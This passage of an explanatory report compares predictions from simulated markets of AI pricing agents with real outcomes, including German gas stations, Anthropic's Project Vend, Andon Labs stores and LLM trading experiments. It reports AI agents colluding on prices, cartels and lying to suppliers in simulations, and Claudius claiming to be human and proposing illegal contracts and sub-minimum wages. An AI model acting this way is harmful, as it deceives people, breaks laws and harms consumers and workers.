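| Duration | Often 10 to 25 rounds | No fixed end, with prompts changing much faster than models |
| Population | Often 12 to 20 agents on one or a few models | Many agents on few base models, so the effective population size may be small |
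| Novelty | A closed list of actions, with small changes to prompts or strategies | New models, tools, products and frauds, and large deliberate redesigns |
| Environment | Designed in advance, with simple customers and little or no law | Customers, rivals and regulators who respond to agents, and costs of switching |

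## Have predictions from simulated competition been checked in the real world?

Researchers have compared simulated competition with real competition in only a few cases, most of which did not involve selection among AI agents. These cases are still the most direct evidence on whether simulated results hold in real competition. Pricing software is the best-studied example, because economists have examined it both in simulations and at German gas stations.

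### How two programs learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices at the same time for similar products. Each firm used a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error and stores what it learns in a table. The program could see both firms' last prices and had 15 prices to choose from. Its table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, each an estimate of the long-run profit from charging a certain price after a certain pair of last prices. After every period, the program updated one entry:

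new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit just earned + δ · best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on later profits, which the researchers set at 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less often over time. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

The researchers measured the result as a profit gain:

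profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% if the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition, and 100% if together they earn as much as a monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random exploration, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs might not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and observed how the other responded. In the most common case, both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, when their cost was 1 and the competitive price was about 1.47. After the cut, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. Such price wars usually ended after five to seven periods, and they made the original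 cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Two further tests served as controls, much like a neutral condition. A program with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and punishment doesn't deter a program that gives little weight to later profits (a low δ). Neither kind learned to collude much. At a δ of 0.35, for example, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 percentage points of that. Adding firms weakened collusion but did not end it. The gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

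The researchers did not remove or copy any programs, so the experiment tested learning rather than selection. At mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if they set a price every five minutes, although their prices began to rise much earlier.

### What happened at German gas stations

Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected competition. They did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they looked for structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) in several measures of pricing behavior that the software would probably affect. About 30% of stations had breaks in more than one measure within four weeks of each other, mostly in mid-2017.

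Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an owner might adopt the software when margins are about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore based their estimates on whether a station's headquarters had adopted it. That decision affects many stations, so it is less likely to be a response to one station's local conditions.

In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that adopting algorithmic pricing raised gas stations' margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices), but only at stations with local competitors. Their 2020 working paper reported that in markets with two stations, average margins did not change when one station adopted it, but rose 28% when both did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) repeats the 28% figure and notes that economists still dispute how large the threat is in other markets.

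The contrast between monopolies and duopolies is the most informative part of this result. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too. The simulations would lead us to expect no increase at those stations, because a monopolist has nobody to collude with.

The two findings agree, but the simulation was not a forecast of the German result, because the stations adopted the software before Calvano and colleagues published their results. The increases also differ in size. At the simulated price of 1.78, the markup over cost was about two-thirds higher than under competition, compared with a 28% increase in Germany. But the simulated increase is measured from full competition, and the German stations may already have been charging more than the competitive price.

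### What price records cannot show

The German data do not show how the software raised margins. It may have learned to punish price cuts, as the simulated programs did, or competing stations may have bought from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss coordination among a supplier's customers in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article based on the German study. They conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

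High prices can also arise without collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that estimate demand from past data and care only about immediate profit. Neither firm punishes the other, yet prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels before a round of price cuts brings them down. Someone who saw only the prices could not tell these firms from colluders.

Forcing one station to cut its price and observing how its rival responds would help to separate these explanations, but outside researchers can't do that. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could obtain the software and test it in a close replica of the market.

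### Programs that meet a stranger

Firms often train software before they use it, so it will face rivals it did not train with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs in markets modeled on those of Calvano and colleagues, then matched each program with a new rival. In the simplest test, the new rival had trained in an identical market, and only the random numbers at the start of training were different. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped rivals, but they let the programs keep learning afterward.

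| Test | Profit gain with old partner | Profit gain with new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues: programs keep learning | 85% | About 20% at first, then recovers to somewhat below the old level |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues: fixed strategies, same costs | 70–87% | About 0% |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues: fixed strategies, partner has different costs | 70–87% | 72% lower on average |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues: fixed strategies, programs see only their own last price | High in some markets | Almost unchanged |

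Collusion broke down because each pair of programs had developed its own way of responding to price changes. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but return to it differently after a cut, so a program from one pair couldn't coordinate with a program from the other. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, or learning details of the training situation that don't hold elsewhere.

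Programs whose only input was their own last price couldn't tailor their strategies to a particular rival, so those strategies still worked with a new one. But the programs also couldn't detect a rival's price cut, so their high profits can't have depended on the kind of punishment that Calvano and colleagues observed.

Both groups found that collusion can return if the programs keep learning, but they disagree on whether this would matter in practice. In Calvano and colleagues' test, relearning took less than a tenth of the original learning time. Eschenbaum and colleagues think it would still take too long in a real market.

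If separately trained programs can't collude with strangers, the rise in margins in Germany is puzzling. The stations' software may have kept learning, or it may have been similar enough in design to coordinate. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider shared design the main danger. The higher margins may also have had nothing to do with learned punishment. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but possibly for the wrong reason, which makes them a less reliable guide to markets with different software.

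Researchers also disagree about how easy it is to exploit trained programs. Calvano and colleagues found little room to exploit theirs after training, because each program's strategy was close to the best response to its partner's. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), researchers overrode some of the trained programs' prices and concluded that such programs are "easy to fool" and risky for a firm that doesn't supervise them closely. A program can therefore earn high profits against the rival it trained with and still be vulnerable to others.

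### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level in simulated markets with few sellers, without needing a million rounds of practice. Innocent-looking changes to the wording of the prompt substantially affected how high prices went. The agents' concern about starting a price war partly explained the results.

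Small differences in how researchers word a prompt can change the result, which makes it hard to forecast how much prices would rise in a real market. Researchers' prompts also may not resemble the ones that firms write, so a useful forecast would need a sample of real prompts. Firms also copy prompts from one another, so wording that happens to keep prices high could spread because it is profitable, even if nobody knows why it works.

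### Simulated shops and real ones

Andon Labs, which built the simulated vending machine business, has also helped run real ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude that runs a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products.

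By the end of the second phase, the business rarely had a losing week and had expanded to New York and London. Claudius ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and had a customer database, better web search and a record of what it had paid for each item. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Since so much changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

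Claudius continued to show other weaknesses. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, which US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

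Like agents in simulated shops, Claudius found suppliers, set prices that covered its costs and kept the real shop going for months. Anthropic reported none of the misconduct seen in the simulated games, such as price-fixing and lying to suppliers. Claudius's main fault was being too generous to customers.

This is only weak evidence that simulations exaggerate misconduct. Claudius had no competing machine in the office to fix prices with. The agents that formed cartels in the simulations also ran on later models than Claudius did, and Sonnet 4.5 had refused to fix prices in those simulations. Claudius's customers were unusual too, because they worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent's limits. Journalists also tested its limits when the Wall Street Journal hosted a machine, and Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they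 quickly manipulated the agent.

In the simulated market, an arithmetic seller that kept losing money went bankrupt, but when Claudius lost money running the shop, its owners gave it a better model and better tools. An observer who looked only at which agents survived would therefore have learned little about which traits were profitable.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna's stock choices were not always good, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that interviewed and hired a barista for a café and delegates purchasing, customer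 messages and logistics to other agents.

The company's café in Stockholm had problems that a simulated vending machine was unlikely to reveal. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of its agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. These stories show that agents can fail because of physical details a designer may not think to simulate. They don't show how often agents fail, because people are more likely to repeat stories like these than to report sensible orders.

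### Simulated customers and traders

Anthropic's employees were harder to deal with than most simulated customers, and a larger comparison suggests this is a general problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used 165 customer service tasks from a benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent served both groups.

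The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the job easier than people did. These models gave all the relevant details at the start, stayed polite and seldom complained about mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate people were harder for the agent to serve, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following role instructions.

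The benchmark's fitness function, an automatic check that compares the final database with the expected result, also matched people's opinions poorly. People judged 70.6% of the interactions that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Selection depends on differences between agents, so easy simulated customers distort it only if they help some agents more than others. In a hypothetical case, agent A completes 80% of tasks with simulated customers and 62% with people, while agent B completes 75% and 66%. An experiment with simulated customers would select A, although B is better with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking whether agents keep the same ranking when people replace the simulated customers on a subset of the tasks. The people in their study were also playing a role, so real customers with their own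 money at stake might differ even more from simulated ones.

Simulated traders can be unrealistic in the opposite way, by being too sensible. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran a classic market experiment in which people often create price bubbles. Traders can hold cash at 5% interest or buy an asset that pays either 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability. The asset is worth its average payment divided by the interest rate, 0.7/0.05 = 14, and the experimenters buy it back at that price after 30 periods.

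The researchers compared nineteen markets of people with markets of twenty copies of one language model. The average human price had a root-mean-square error of about 21 units from the true value of 14, compared with about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. Three of the six models, including GPT-3.5, produced price patterns that the researchers classed as closest to human ones, though with much smaller errors. The researchers concluded that language-model markets should not stand in for human ones. The human markets were also laboratory experiments, so the comparison does not extend to real exchanges, and all the models are now old.

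AI traders don't need to behave like people for a simulation to forecast how they will compete. But the most textbook-like traders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, didn't earn the most. When all six models traded together, they came third and fifth, behind Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The order could easily be luck, since the gap between first and last was only about 3% and there were only three such markets. Still, the results give no sign that selection on profit would have favored the models that priced the asset best.

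### A strategy that worked on hardware

The clearest success involved actual selection, in maritime capture the flag, where two teams of three vehicles try to carry each other's flags home. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's simulator, which also supports deployment on hardware. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for the 2026 contest, starting from four handwritten strategies. As in Digital Red Queen, a language model rewrote the programs, and each new champion joined a growing pool of opponents. The system also gave extra weight to whichever opponent was hardest for the champion.

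The resulting program came third in the contest's simulated competition and first in the round-robin on hardware, so its skill carried over to physical machines even though its rank changed. We can't tell from one contest how often skill carries over this way, and a team whose program won in simulation but failed on hardware would have less reason to write a paper about it.

Tests against unfamiliar opponents give some idea of why the method worked. In three runs with one language model, the method's programs won 74% of games against opponents they had trained with and 62% against new ones. For a rival method that trained programs against a fixed set of opponents, the win rate fell from 78% to 34%, much as the pricing programs failed when they met new partners. However, the new method also used more computing time, and in single-run tests, careful scoring appeared to matter more than the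 growing pool of opponents. Scores from three games per opponent were almost unrelated to scores from 20 to 40 games, so a system that relied on the short tests would have been selecting programs largely by luck.

### What the successful predictions have in common

Simulations did best when they predicted something narrow and the real setting used nearly the same rules. The evolved program played the same game on hardware as in the simulator. The sales pitches that El and Zou trained on simulated shoppers won almost exactly as often with people as with the simulated shoppers, and both groups had to choose between two texts. Sellers at the German gas stations could change prices often and respond to each other, as in the simulated markets. The prediction that held there was about direction.

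Predictions did worse when the outcome depended on particular rivals or on how people behave. When Eschenbaum and colleagues changed only the partner, collusion disappeared. Anthropic's employees exploited an agent's kindness in ways that polite simulated customers would not. An economy of competing AI agents would contain many unfamiliar rivals and many demanding people, so it is more like these cases than the boat game.

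In these checks, the researchers measured prices, profits, captured flags and completed tasks, but not coherence. They evolved a population of agents only in the boat game.

Project Vend comes closest to providing relevant evidence. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though a full refund costs the shop more than a discount on the same item. The agents may have valued customers' goodwill differently depending on what the request was called. They may also have had good reasons, since a customer with a broken product deserves a refund more than one who wants a bargain. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving such an agent requests that cost the shop the same amount and differ only in name. If they repeated the test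 as owners replaced unprofitable agents and copied profitable ones, they would have the first field data on whether selection makes agents more coherent.
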